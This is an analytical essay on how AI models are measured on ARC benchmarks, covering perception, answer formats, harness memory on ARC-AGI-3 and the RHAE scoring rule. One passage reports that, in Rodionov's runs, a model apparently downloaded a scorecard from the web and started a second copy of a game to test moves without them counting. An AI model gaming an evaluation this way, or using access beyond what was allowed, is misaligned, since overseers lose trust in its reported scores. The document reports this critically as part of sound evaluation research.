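The researchers attribute the whole improvement to better perception, since the rules became no easier. But the descriptions also give the model more text to work with before it answers, which may explain part of the improvement. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length by default, and writing things out helps such models on many tasks. A comparison with equally long text that didn't describe the pictures would show how much of the improvement came from the extra text.

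A more serious objection is that the prompts told the model to describe what people would notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the rotation puzzle, a description that mentions "a green shape and a separate block with a yellow cell" already provides much of the solution, because it picks one of the many ways to group the grid's 25 cells. It doesn't state the rule, but it narrows down the rules worth considering.

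Whether this is a flaw depends on whether grouping cells into objects counts as seeing or reasoning. Wang and colleagues count it as seeing because people do it without effort. That is reasonable for a solid green shape on a black background, but less convincing when two shapes overlap or when the correct grouping only becomes clear after comparing several examples.

The study, published in December 2025, also used old models (GPT-4o from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023), so its results are weak evidence about the perception of current models. Mini-ARC is much simpler than ARC-AGI-2, where the reasoning steps are presumably harder and make up more of the gap.

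### Text grids and pictures on the ARC tests

The experiment used pictures, but language models usually get ARC puzzles as text. Wang and colleagues say that most frontier models take these benchmarks as vision-language models, but Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that methods based on language models generally turn the grids into text. This matches what we know about individual tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think got its ARC tasks as digits, and o3 got the ConceptARC tasks as digits while people saw them as pictures.

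When a model is given a task as digits, an inability to read pictures can't explain its low score. But reading a table of digits has its own difficulties. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 30 digits apart in the text, and the model has to work out that they are neighbours. On ARC-AGI-3, results with a harness from Duke University suggest that perception was not what held models back.

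Hu and colleagues tested how well a purely visual approach could solve ARC puzzles. Their small network, with 18 million parameters, uses no language and treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. It places the grid on a larger canvas, at a random position and size, and processes it in small patches that can contain several colours. They trained the network only on ARC puzzles and artificial variations of them, and used test-time training on each new puzzle.

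The network solved 54.5 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4 percent. Hu and colleagues compare these results with a human average of 60.2 percent. Another reported human score on the same set, 64 percent, would put people slightly ahead of the combination.

Removing the visual features cut the score roughly in half, to about 27 percent, with the same kind of training. These features encode which cells are near each other in two dimensions, and that a shape stays the same when it moves or changes size. How a system represents the grid can therefore greatly affect its score, even when the puzzles don't change.

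This doesn't show that language models failed because they lacked such features. The visual network trained on ARC puzzles and adapted to each new one, so its score reflects a lot of practice as well as good representation. Better representation alone was not enough for the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the network solved only 8.3 percent, or 11.1 percent as an ensemble, though it had trained only on puzzles from the first test.

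Giving a model pictures isn't enough by itself either. Li and Xu (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, trained a vision transformer, a standard type of image network, on a million examples of each ARC task, and it still failed on most tasks. They blamed a basic deficiency in that type of network. After they changed how it represents the grid, it solved nearly every test grid on more than half of the 400 tasks. Hu and colleagues later got good results on new puzzles with a fairly standard vision transformer by changing the input, how positions are represented, and the training. The failure Li and Xu found was real, but it was easier to fix than the word "inherent" in their summary suggests.

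Claude Opus 5's high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 make it unlikely that presenting the puzzles as text is still a major barrier. If it received the puzzles as digits, as Gemini 3 did, current models can find most of the rules without seeing a picture. Text input may have held back earlier models, but models did not need better image processing to improve.

### Writing the answer in the required form

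A model can also work out the right answer but make a mistake writing it down. An ARC answer is a grid in which every cell must be correct. If a model writes each cell correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a three-by-three grid right 99 percent of the time but a 30-by-30 grid only 41 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues found signs of this in their network. They showed it 510 shifted and resized versions of each test grid and took its most frequent answer. This raised its accuracy from 35.9 to 49.8 percent with a single answer allowed. They suggest that the strict requirement about cells may explain why the gain was so large. The network had often learned the task's rule well enough to produce the correct grid, but not reliably on the first attempt.

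Other tests require an answer in a format that a program can read, often JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve competition maths problems either in ordinary prose or in a detailed JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the final answer.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
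|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed prose prompt asked for the same information as the JSON form but without the fields. Haiku lost 8 points with this longer prompt and another 28 with the JSON format, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

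Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its JSON answers were long and the limit on answer length cut many of them off. This is a clear measurement artifact that can be fixed by raising the limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss, however, stayed at 28 points even when Fan quadrupled the limit and no answer was cut off.

Fan thinks that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, which would explain why a strong model like Sonnet isn't affected. A second experiment supports this. When the models reasoned freely first and put the result into JSON afterwards, Haiku's score rose from 54.3 to 82.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, recovering about 80 and 87 percent of what they had lost. This suggests the models could do much of the maths when they didn't have to format the answer at the same time.

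The idea of spare capacity is hard to test, though. Haiku and Sonnet did almost equally well on these problems when they could answer freely, but only Haiku did worse when it had to answer in JSON. So we can't tell from a model's score on free-form answers how much a required format will lower that score.

The effects also depend heavily on the task and the format. On easier school maths, no format made a statistically significant difference for any of the four models. Fan cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini lost 9 points, not a significant drop, when it had to produce valid JSON without the long list of fields. But its score fell from 60 to 10 percent when it had to answer through a forced tool call, which prevented it from reasoning first.

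None of these tasks are easy for people, so the sizes of the drops don't carry over to ARC or SimpleBench. But the study gives a reason to check the answer format when a weaker model fails, especially if the model has to reason and fill in a form at the same time.

### Looking at probabilities instead of answers

Researchers don't need a model to answer in a particular format if they look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. For example, in the false-belief test from child psychology, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a green one. Maxi should look in the blue cupboard because he didn't see the move, so researchers can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "blue" than to "green".

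A model that has only learned to continue text, without further training to answer questions, may respond to this with another question or a new paragraph of the story. A grader would mark that wrong. The researcher can instead calculate

log P(blue) − log P(green),

and count the model as right if the result is positive. Suppose the model gives "blue" a 4 percent chance as the next word, "green" 1 percent, and various other words the remaining 95. It would probably write something else, but it still considers "blue" four times as likely as "green".

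van Duijn and colleagues say that probabilities can show a competence which such a model can't express in the required format. They cite Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, who tested 17 models on 192 versions of the false-belief test. That study measured only probabilities, so it can't show how much worse the models would have done with a formatted answer. The comparison by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested grammar both ways, is better support for the general point.

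What Kouwenhoven and colleagues do show is that probabilities depend on the wording too. Some questions ended with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and others with "Ed goes to get the keys from the". In half of the stories, Ed had seen someone move the keys, so he knew where they were. These are the scores of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions:

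| Story | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| Ed did not see the move | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| Ed saw the move | 18.8% | 89.6% |

The model usually chose the old location when the wording was "thinks", whether or not Ed had seen the move. A researcher who used only the classic version of the test, with "thinks" and a false belief, would have concluded that the model was excellent at tracking beliefs, but with "goes to get" the model would have seemed barely better than guessing.

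Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often say "thinks" when someone is wrong, and that models learn this association from text. To test this, they measured how a smaller model's internal activity changed, on average, when a question said "thinks" instead of "goes to get". Adding this change to the model's activity on "goes to get" questions had the same effect as using the word "thinks": the model became more accurate when Ed had a false belief and less accurate when he had a true one. So the wording can interfere with whatever ability the model has to track beliefs.

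People have a similar bias. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open models with 613 people and found that the word "thinks" pushed people towards the old location about as strongly as it did the typical model. But people were much better at taking into account what the character had seen. They got 82.7 percent right, while the best models got 74.5 percent and the average model 56.4 percent.

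The models didn't have to write an answer here, so a difficult answer format can't explain the gap. The gap is reasonable evidence that these open models track beliefs less well than people do. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which they think might do better.

### When a perception failure counts as a missing ability

Whether misreading a picture is an artifact depends on what someone concludes from the score. If they conclude that a model can't infer new rules, then reading the grid is an auxiliary condition, and a failure to read it is weak evidence about inference. The ARC designers make this easier to decide because they treat recognising objects as prior knowledge that the solver brings to the test. If a model lacks that knowledge, its low score isn't a fair measure of how efficiently it learns new skills.

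Misreading a picture is evidence that a model can't do what people do with pictures, though the ability it lacks is perception rather than reasoning. An assistant that can't find a button on a screen fails at its task, even if it could have reasoned well about a good description of the screen. ClockBench tests whether models can read clocks, so misreading one should count as a failure.

If a model solves a problem in prose but fails when it must answer in JSON, its JSON score underestimates its maths ability. But the failure is a real limitation for a company that needs the model to fill in forms while it reasons, unless the company can let the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards.

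The hardest cases are puzzles in which seeing and reasoning can't be separated. Suppose a grid shows a cross inside a square, and the solver can learn that they count as one object only by comparing the grid with the other examples. A model that describes each grid separately can't know this, however accurately it perceives each one. If it fails because it never reconsiders its first description, it has failed at reasoning, even though a grader reading its answer would see only that it picked out the wrong object.

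## Memory, tools and instructions given to the model

Someone playing an ARC-AGI-3 game remembers their goal and what their last few moves did. A language model has no memory of its own between replies. Its only record of the game is what the harness sends with the new frame, so the same model can do much better with one harness than with another.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what a harness for these games can control: the form in which the model sees each frame, how much history it keeps, which tools it has, how it organises its planning, and how many times it can be called. Harnesses also differ in how closely they are tailored to the test. A minimal harness gives every model the same plain interface and little else. A provider-memory harness adds features that an AI company offers all its customers for handling long conversations. A test-specific harness contains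 software or instructions written for the games, such as a template for a program that simulates them.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses: a minimal harness called Standard and a provider-memory harness called the Provider Adapter. It tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

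| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings, but the adapter's score was at least 35 points higher at every setting. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize bases scores on a single run, so the small differences between the adapter's scores mean little.

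The adapter also cost less, at about $315 per game at the max setting, compared with about $475 for the Standard harness. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). People cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What the model forgets between moves

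OpenAI had found the same kind of effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened at each move with the official harness of the time:

1. The model received the new frame and the history so far, and reasoned about them privately.
2. It replied with a move and often a brief note.
3. The harness kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning.
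4. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed the last two steps. Its version kept the private reasoning, and when the conversation grew too long, it summarised the earlier part instead of cutting it off, which OpenAI calls compaction. The Provider Adapter does both for Astra. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning because OpenAI hides it.

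A frame has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 frames, and a hard level can take about fifty moves. A model could therefore lose the start of a level before reaching the end. In the game g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use ghosts to hold switches open (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). The current frame doesn't show where a ghost will go next, so a player who has forgotten the path can't plan around it.

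Losing its earlier reasoning hurts a model even when it can still see the old frames, because it has to work out the rules again at every move. If it gets them right 98 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will be right on every move of a fifty-move level only 36 percent of the time. A model that keeps its conclusion needs to be right only once, though it will also keep a wrong conclusion.

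On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness. With OpenAI's two changes, it scored 38.3 percent and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games. By that estimate, the two changes closed about 25 points of the 35-point gap between the model and the average tester. OpenAI ran this test and had a stake in the result, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

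For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had previously examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why those two models failed. OpenAI began by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the same way, and at first it also thought the model wasn't very bright. A trace can show that a model misunderstood the game at move 30, but not whether it would still have misunderstood if its thoughts from move 29 had been available.

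In the Astra table, the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Much of that gain must therefore come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter continues the conversation. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score with only one of the two features, so we can't say how much each contributes.

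With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and chance could also have played a part because the results come from single runs.

The Standard harness therefore tests whether a model writes down what it will need later, as well as how it explores and plans. Astra seems to be good at taking notes. ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Some of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent may come from better note-taking. This is a real ability, but ARC Prize did not test it in its human players, who had no scratch pad and relied on memory.

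### The Duke harness and PRO-LONG

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation paid researchers to build harnesses for three of the benchmark's games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A Duke University team's harness let the model run Python code to search and process the record of its moves. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without this harness and 97.1 percent with it. On bp35, the model scored 0 percent both with and without it.

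The Foundation concludes from this that trouble reading the frames can't have held the model back, since it read the same frames in both runs on tr87. This seems right, at least for that game. The Foundation also concludes that success with a specially built harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* repeats this second conclusion, describing the 97.1 percent as a result on a known game.

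But tr87 isn't one of the three games the Foundation names. By the Foundation's own account, the harness raised the score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a game its builders hadn't seen, so in that case success carried over. The failure on bp35 is weak evidence that success doesn't carry over, because most people failed that game too.

The Duke team later developed this approach into PRO-LONG. After every action, the harness logs the action number, the level, the model's plan, the move and the resulting board to a file, without omitting or summarising anything. The model searches this file with text search or code it writes. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4 percent on the 25 public games, though its official score on the semi-private games was 0.5 percent.

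Fox and colleagues also tested the same coding agent without the log. Across three models, the log added between 15.7 and 21 points, so Claude Opus 4.6 must have scored roughly 21 to 27 percent without it. Even without the log, the agent could run code, save notes in files and keep a long stretch of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tools from that of memory. But the log helped most clearly in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules, as we would expect if memory was the problem.

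The Foundation objects to harnesses that raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without improving performance in any other domain, and it is hard to say whether PRO-LONG is one of them. It also raised scores on NetHack, an old dungeon game, in the best case doubling them, and its prompt is only about 30 lines long. But its builders had worked on ARC-AGI-3 from early on and may have made choices that suit that benchmark.

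ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, in a sandbox where it could execute code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote programs for pathfinding, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize presents this as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had no way to run code. Code also lets a model try a thousand moves in its own simulation of a game, while ARC Prize counts only the moves it makes in the real game.

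### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Claude Opus 5 has an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16 percent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for the same model with the company's own harness. Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Strands also describes its harness as the one developers use in ordinary products, but the code it shows borrows its tools and log from PRO-LONG and prompts the model for a file of game moves.

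Strands says that an NVIDIA harness called AVO scored 100 percent with Claude Opus 5, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that an NVIDIA harness cleared every level with the same model. Neither says which games NVIDIA used, but they were almost certainly the public ones, because the other sets aren't available to outside researchers (*Schema*, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol provides a better comparison, since several groups have tested it on the same 25 public games.

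| Harness used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Tycho | 100% |

The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) instructs the model to write a program that reduces each frame to the few facts that matter and predicts what every action will do. After each turn, the model compares the prediction with the real frame and corrects the program if they differ. Once the predictions are reliable, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. *Tycho* (2026) uses a similar idea and also reached 100 percent with Claude Opus 5, so both models finished even bp35. With Claude Opus 4.8, the Tycho harness scored 79 percent when the model kept organised records but built no simulation.

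These scores do not prove that a harness would do as well on new games. Tycho's developers chose their design by comparing versions on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* relies on self-reported scores for ARC-AGI-3, and solutions to public games are easy to find. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves.

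Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, found that models can take such shortcuts without anyone intending it. With an early version of his harness, the model appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web during a run on the game dc22. In another run, it seems to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without those moves counting. He discarded the old results, removed every mention of ARC and the games' names, and blocked web access.

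It is also unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the private ones. According to the Foundation's April paper, the public games are easier for both people and AI, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public set is harder than the semi-private one. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better, but that is only one model. People's completion rates on the public games therefore don't reliably show how they did on the private ones.

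Memory and tools don't guarantee a high score either. An adapted version of OpenClaw, a general agent harness, had memory and code execution but scored only 5.2 percent when the Foundation tested it in May, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The score also depends on how the harness organises these resources and on the model inside it.

### Testing the model or the whole system

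The Foundation wants to measure how well a model handles tasks nobody prepared it for, and it compares the official test to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. A designer who knows the games can build much of the solution into the harness, and the score then partly reflects the designer's intelligence. The Foundation's replay harness is the extreme case, because it scored 100 percent and no one would credit the model with that result.

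After OpenAI published its results in July, Chollet clarified which setups he accepts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that a company offers all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepts this if they clearly report the settings and costs.

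OpenAI replied to the original policy that no benchmark measures a model by itself, and that a harness that discards reasoning is also a design choice, which affects some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so treating all models alike can put one of them at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, the dispute is partly about whether ARC Prize used an older interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, some of Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the test setup.

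Another objection to the policy is that ARC Prize could let outside harnesses compete on the private games, where a harness that works only on the public games would do poorly. It does this for a few open-source entries, which have to finish within 12 hours and spend no more than $10,000. A score counts only if it is within 15 points of the entry's score on the public games. This would detect a harness with stored solutions, but not one with good general advice about this kind of game, which the Foundation also wants to exclude.

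TNW argues that an assembled system achieved Astra's 99.9 percent score, while the product on sale is a model. But it also notes that any developer can switch on the features the adapter uses. The objection is stronger against a harness that someone has to build for the games.

The boundary between model and system also changes over time. The Foundation notes that outside researchers first applied step-by-step reasoning to a finished model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. It expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. It also admits that a company could already be running tools behind its interface without ARC Prize knowing. Even the official score may therefore measure a model combined with tools.

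The Provider Adapter is probably the fairest of these setups for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their own memories and couldn't run code. Failing with the Standard harness doesn't show that a model is worse than people at learning a new game, though ARC Prize may be right that this harness is also a legitimate test and that a future AGI should be able to pass it. To make the Standard harness a fair comparison, ARC Prize could ask people to play as the models do, with only the game record and their own notes after each move.

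### Whether people and models got the same instructions

ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI exactly the same testing procedure, so that no one benefits from extra information or strategy. Neither the people nor the models learned the rules of a game in advance, and both had the same actions available. If anything, the models' prompt was slightly more explicit, since it told them they were playing a game and that the goal was to win.

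OpenAI points out that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them and can't see their score as they play, so they don't know that using fewer moves is better. The people were paid for finishing games, not for finishing them quickly, but some reset a level they had already worked out to solve it more efficiently, so they evidently thought the number of moves mattered. This difference may put models at a disadvantage, but probably not a big one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed only the memory settings, even though the model still didn't know how the scoring worked.

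The instructions about memory may matter more. The March prompt included a request to reply with the exact action to take and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but no warning that the model would lose its private reasoning. A model that followed the request literally would answer with a single move and keep almost nothing of what it had worked out. People don't need this warning because they remember their plans between moves. Adding the warning to the prompt and rerunning the test would be an easy way to find out how much its absence lowered the models' scores.

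Some of the outside harnesses give the models an advantage over the human players. Rodionov's prompt, which is around 600 lines long by Fox and colleagues' count, includes instructions to write a simulator of the game and keep it up to date. The human players got no such advice.

### Running the March models again

The four models that scored 0.5 percent or less in March were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published a Provider Adapter score for any of them. It has promised to report scores from both harnesses from now on, but that may not cover older models.

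The closest evidence comes from third-party harnesses. GPT-5.4, which scored 0.2 percent in March, reached 41.3 percent on the public games with Rodionov's harness and completely solved 8 of the 25. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4 percent with PRO-LONG. Both scores are fairly close to OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester, and together they make it hard to maintain that the March models couldn't learn such games. But both models could also write and run code, and GPT-5.4 had detailed instructions and up to about 48 hours for a difficult game. We therefore can't tell from these results how the models would do if a better memory were the only change.

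Running GPT-5.4 with the adapter on the semi-private games would help show whether its low score reflects the memory conditions or a missing ability. If the score rose from 0.2 percent to, say, 40 percent, most of that rise would be due to the memory conditions, and the March score would have greatly understated the model's ability to learn new games. If it stayed below 1 percent, forgetting would not have been the main obstacle, and the case for a missing ability would be much stronger. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent on the same games, would be a useful second case.

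Testing an old model also helps rule out new training as the cause of a higher score. A newer model may do better because its developer has trained it on similar games since March. If OpenAI still serves the same version of GPT-5.4, a higher score would have to come from the new conditions or from chance. A score that stayed low would be harder to interpret, because older models may have had less training in using compaction. ARC Prize would also have to use different memory features for models from other companies, which brings back Chollet's parity problem.

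Even a large rise in GPT-5.4's score would not explain all the progress since March, because scores with the Standard harness have also risen steeply. Newer models can evidently do something with that harness that older ones couldn't, even if part of it is keeping better notes.

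## How the scoring rule changes the size of the gap

The measured gap between people and models depends partly on how heavily the scoring rule penalises inefficient or unfinished work. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that finishes every level of a game but takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25 percent. A rule that only counted finished levels would give it 100 percent.

### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

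The ARC-AGI-3 score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For level l, let h_l be the human baseline, which is a number of actions, and let a_l be the number of actions the model took. If the model finishes the level, its level score is

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²),

and if it doesn't, S_l is 0. A game has n levels, and a player has to finish each one to reach the next. If the model finishes the first k levels, its game score is

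E = min(C, W), where

C = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

W = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + k × S_k) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

W is a weighted average of the level scores. Later levels count more because early levels are meant to be easy. C is the highest score a model can get for the levels it finished, however fast it was. The final score is the average of E over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls do not count.

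These are the scores for a game with five levels, with and without the squaring:

| How the model plays | RHAE | Without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Every level at human pace | 100% | 100% |
| Every level, with twice the human actions | 25% | 50% |
| Every level, with three times the human actions | 11% | 33% |
| Human pace on levels 1 to 4, twice the actions on level 5 | 75% | 83% |
| Only levels 1 to 3, at human pace | 40% | 40% |

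Squaring changes which model scores higher. A model that solves the whole game at half the human pace gets 25 percent, which is less than a model that never solves the two hardest levels. Without squaring, the slower model would score higher.

The public games have six to ten levels, so the early levels count for even less than in this example. A player who finishes the first three levels at human pace scores 21 percent in a seven-level game and 11 percent in a ten-level game.

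### Where the 1.15 cap applies

The equation in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, as min(1.15, h_l / a_l)², which would let a level score up to 1.15², or about 132 percent. But the paper's text gives a maximum of 115 percent, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also says that a model that beats the human baseline can receive "at most 1.15" for a level. *Schema* and *Witness* (2026), which both use the score, apply the cap after squaring, so the paper's equation is almost certainly a mistake.

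Whether the cap applies before or after squaring affects how much a fast level can make up for a slow one. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first four of five levels. It can still score 100 percent for the game if it takes about 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the last level with the cap after squaring, or 68 percent more with the cap before squaring. Under either version, speed on other levels can't make up for an unsolved level.

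### From the second-best person to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline for each level became the median player and the cap on a level's score rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

ARC Prize changed the baseline because, in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. It changed the cap because, under the old one, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 percent.

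Suppose six people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 24. The new baseline is 36, the "upper median", which for an even number of people is the slower of the two middle results. The score for a model that takes 48 actions rises from 25 to 56 percent. A model that can't solve the level scores zero under either baseline.

This helps explain why the changes raised the scores of the models of the time so little. ARC Prize puts the overall effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) lists what appear to be the original March scores, and none of the four launch models gained more than a quarter of a percentage point between that list and the Foundation's April paper. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so something else must have changed, such as the games or the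 runs.

*VISTA* (2026) notes that the new baseline is still fairly strict because it uses only the people who finished the level. When only two or three people finish, the upper median is the second-best result, the same as under the old baseline. Judging by the released human runs, this applies to the last level of five of the 25 public games. For AI GameStore, another set of games that *VISTA* uses, the baseline is the median of everyone who played.

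### The cut-off at five times the human count

To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It argues that this hardly matters, because a level finished at that pace would score only 4 percent.

A model stopped by the cut-off on one level also loses the chance to play later levels. Suppose a model needs six times as many actions as a human to work out level 1 of a five-level game, then plays the rest at human pace. It would score 93.5 percent without the cut-off, but scores zero with it.

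StochasticGoose, an agent in the 2025 preview competition, learned in roughly this way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it spent nearly 350 moves on the game vc33 clicking without result, then learned what it could click and made progress. People need fewer than five moves for the first level of that game, so a limit of five times the baseline would probably have stopped the agent long before it learned what to click. StochasticGoose was a small network that learned by trial and error, and we don't know how often language models would recover from such a slow start.

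People had time limits but no limit on actions. A person who took six times the median number of actions could still count as having solved a game, while a model that took that many would count as failing.

### The case for and against squaring

The Foundation's first reason for counting actions is to penalise brute force. In the preview, an agent called Explore It Till You Solve It tried nearly everything and finished 12 levels, using 278,158 actions. Another agent, Fluxonian, finished only 5 levels but used 11,890 actions. ARC Prize gave Fluxonian the higher score, 8.0 percent compared with 3.6 percent. If the score had counted only finished levels, Explore It Till You Solve It would have been far ahead.

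But this argument supports counting actions more than it supports squaring. A model that takes 100 times as many actions as a person would score only 1 percent even without squaring. Squaring lowers the score by the most percentage points when a model takes about twice as many actions as a person, from 50 percent to 25 percent. The Foundation argues separately that 50 percent is too generous for such a model and makes it hard to tell near-human play from much weaker play.

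The critic momom2 sees no good reason for the squared penalty (*momom2's shortform*). momom2 thinks it makes the score close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches people, and informative mainly when a model is already near human level. If so, slow progress would look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

This is partly true. If a model's efficiency h/a rises steadily from 0.1 to 1.0, its score on a level rises from 1 to 25 percent over roughly the first half of the improvement and from 25 to 100 percent over the second. The cut-off makes the beginning flatter still, since any efficiency below 0.2 counts as zero. But the curve does not get steep enough to produce the jumps we have seen.

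The cut-off also limits how much squaring can lower a score. A model that finishes a level within the limit has an efficiency of at least 0.2, so squaring divides its level score by five at most. The best launch score, 0.5 percent, could therefore have been no more than 2.5 percent without squaring. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent on the semi-private games in May, according to *Schema*, and would have scored at most 7.5 percent without squaring. Two months later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, and its score without squaring would have been about the same or higher. Scores would therefore have risen steeply between these two models even without squaring.

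The bound is weaker if we care about how many levels a model finished, because early levels also carry little weight. In a seven-level game, finishing only the first two levels at the slowest permitted pace earns 0.4 percent. A model that did this in every game would finish 29 percent of the levels but score close to zero. We need completion data to find out whether low scores arise this way.

### What completion data shows

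*OPINE-World* (2026) compares several agent systems on the 183 levels of the public games, using the same scoring rules for each.

| System | Levels finished | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 160 (87%) | 78.4% |
| baseline1 | 146 (80%) | 63.7% |
| OPINE-World without its exploration guide | 126 (69%) | 58.2% |
| DreamTeam | 98 (54%) | 38.1% |
| Continual | 64 (35%) | 20.5% |
| OpenClaw | 28 (15%) | 5.2% |

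The score is always 9 to 16 points lower than the share of levels finished. It rises fairly steadily as that share rises, without sudden jumps.

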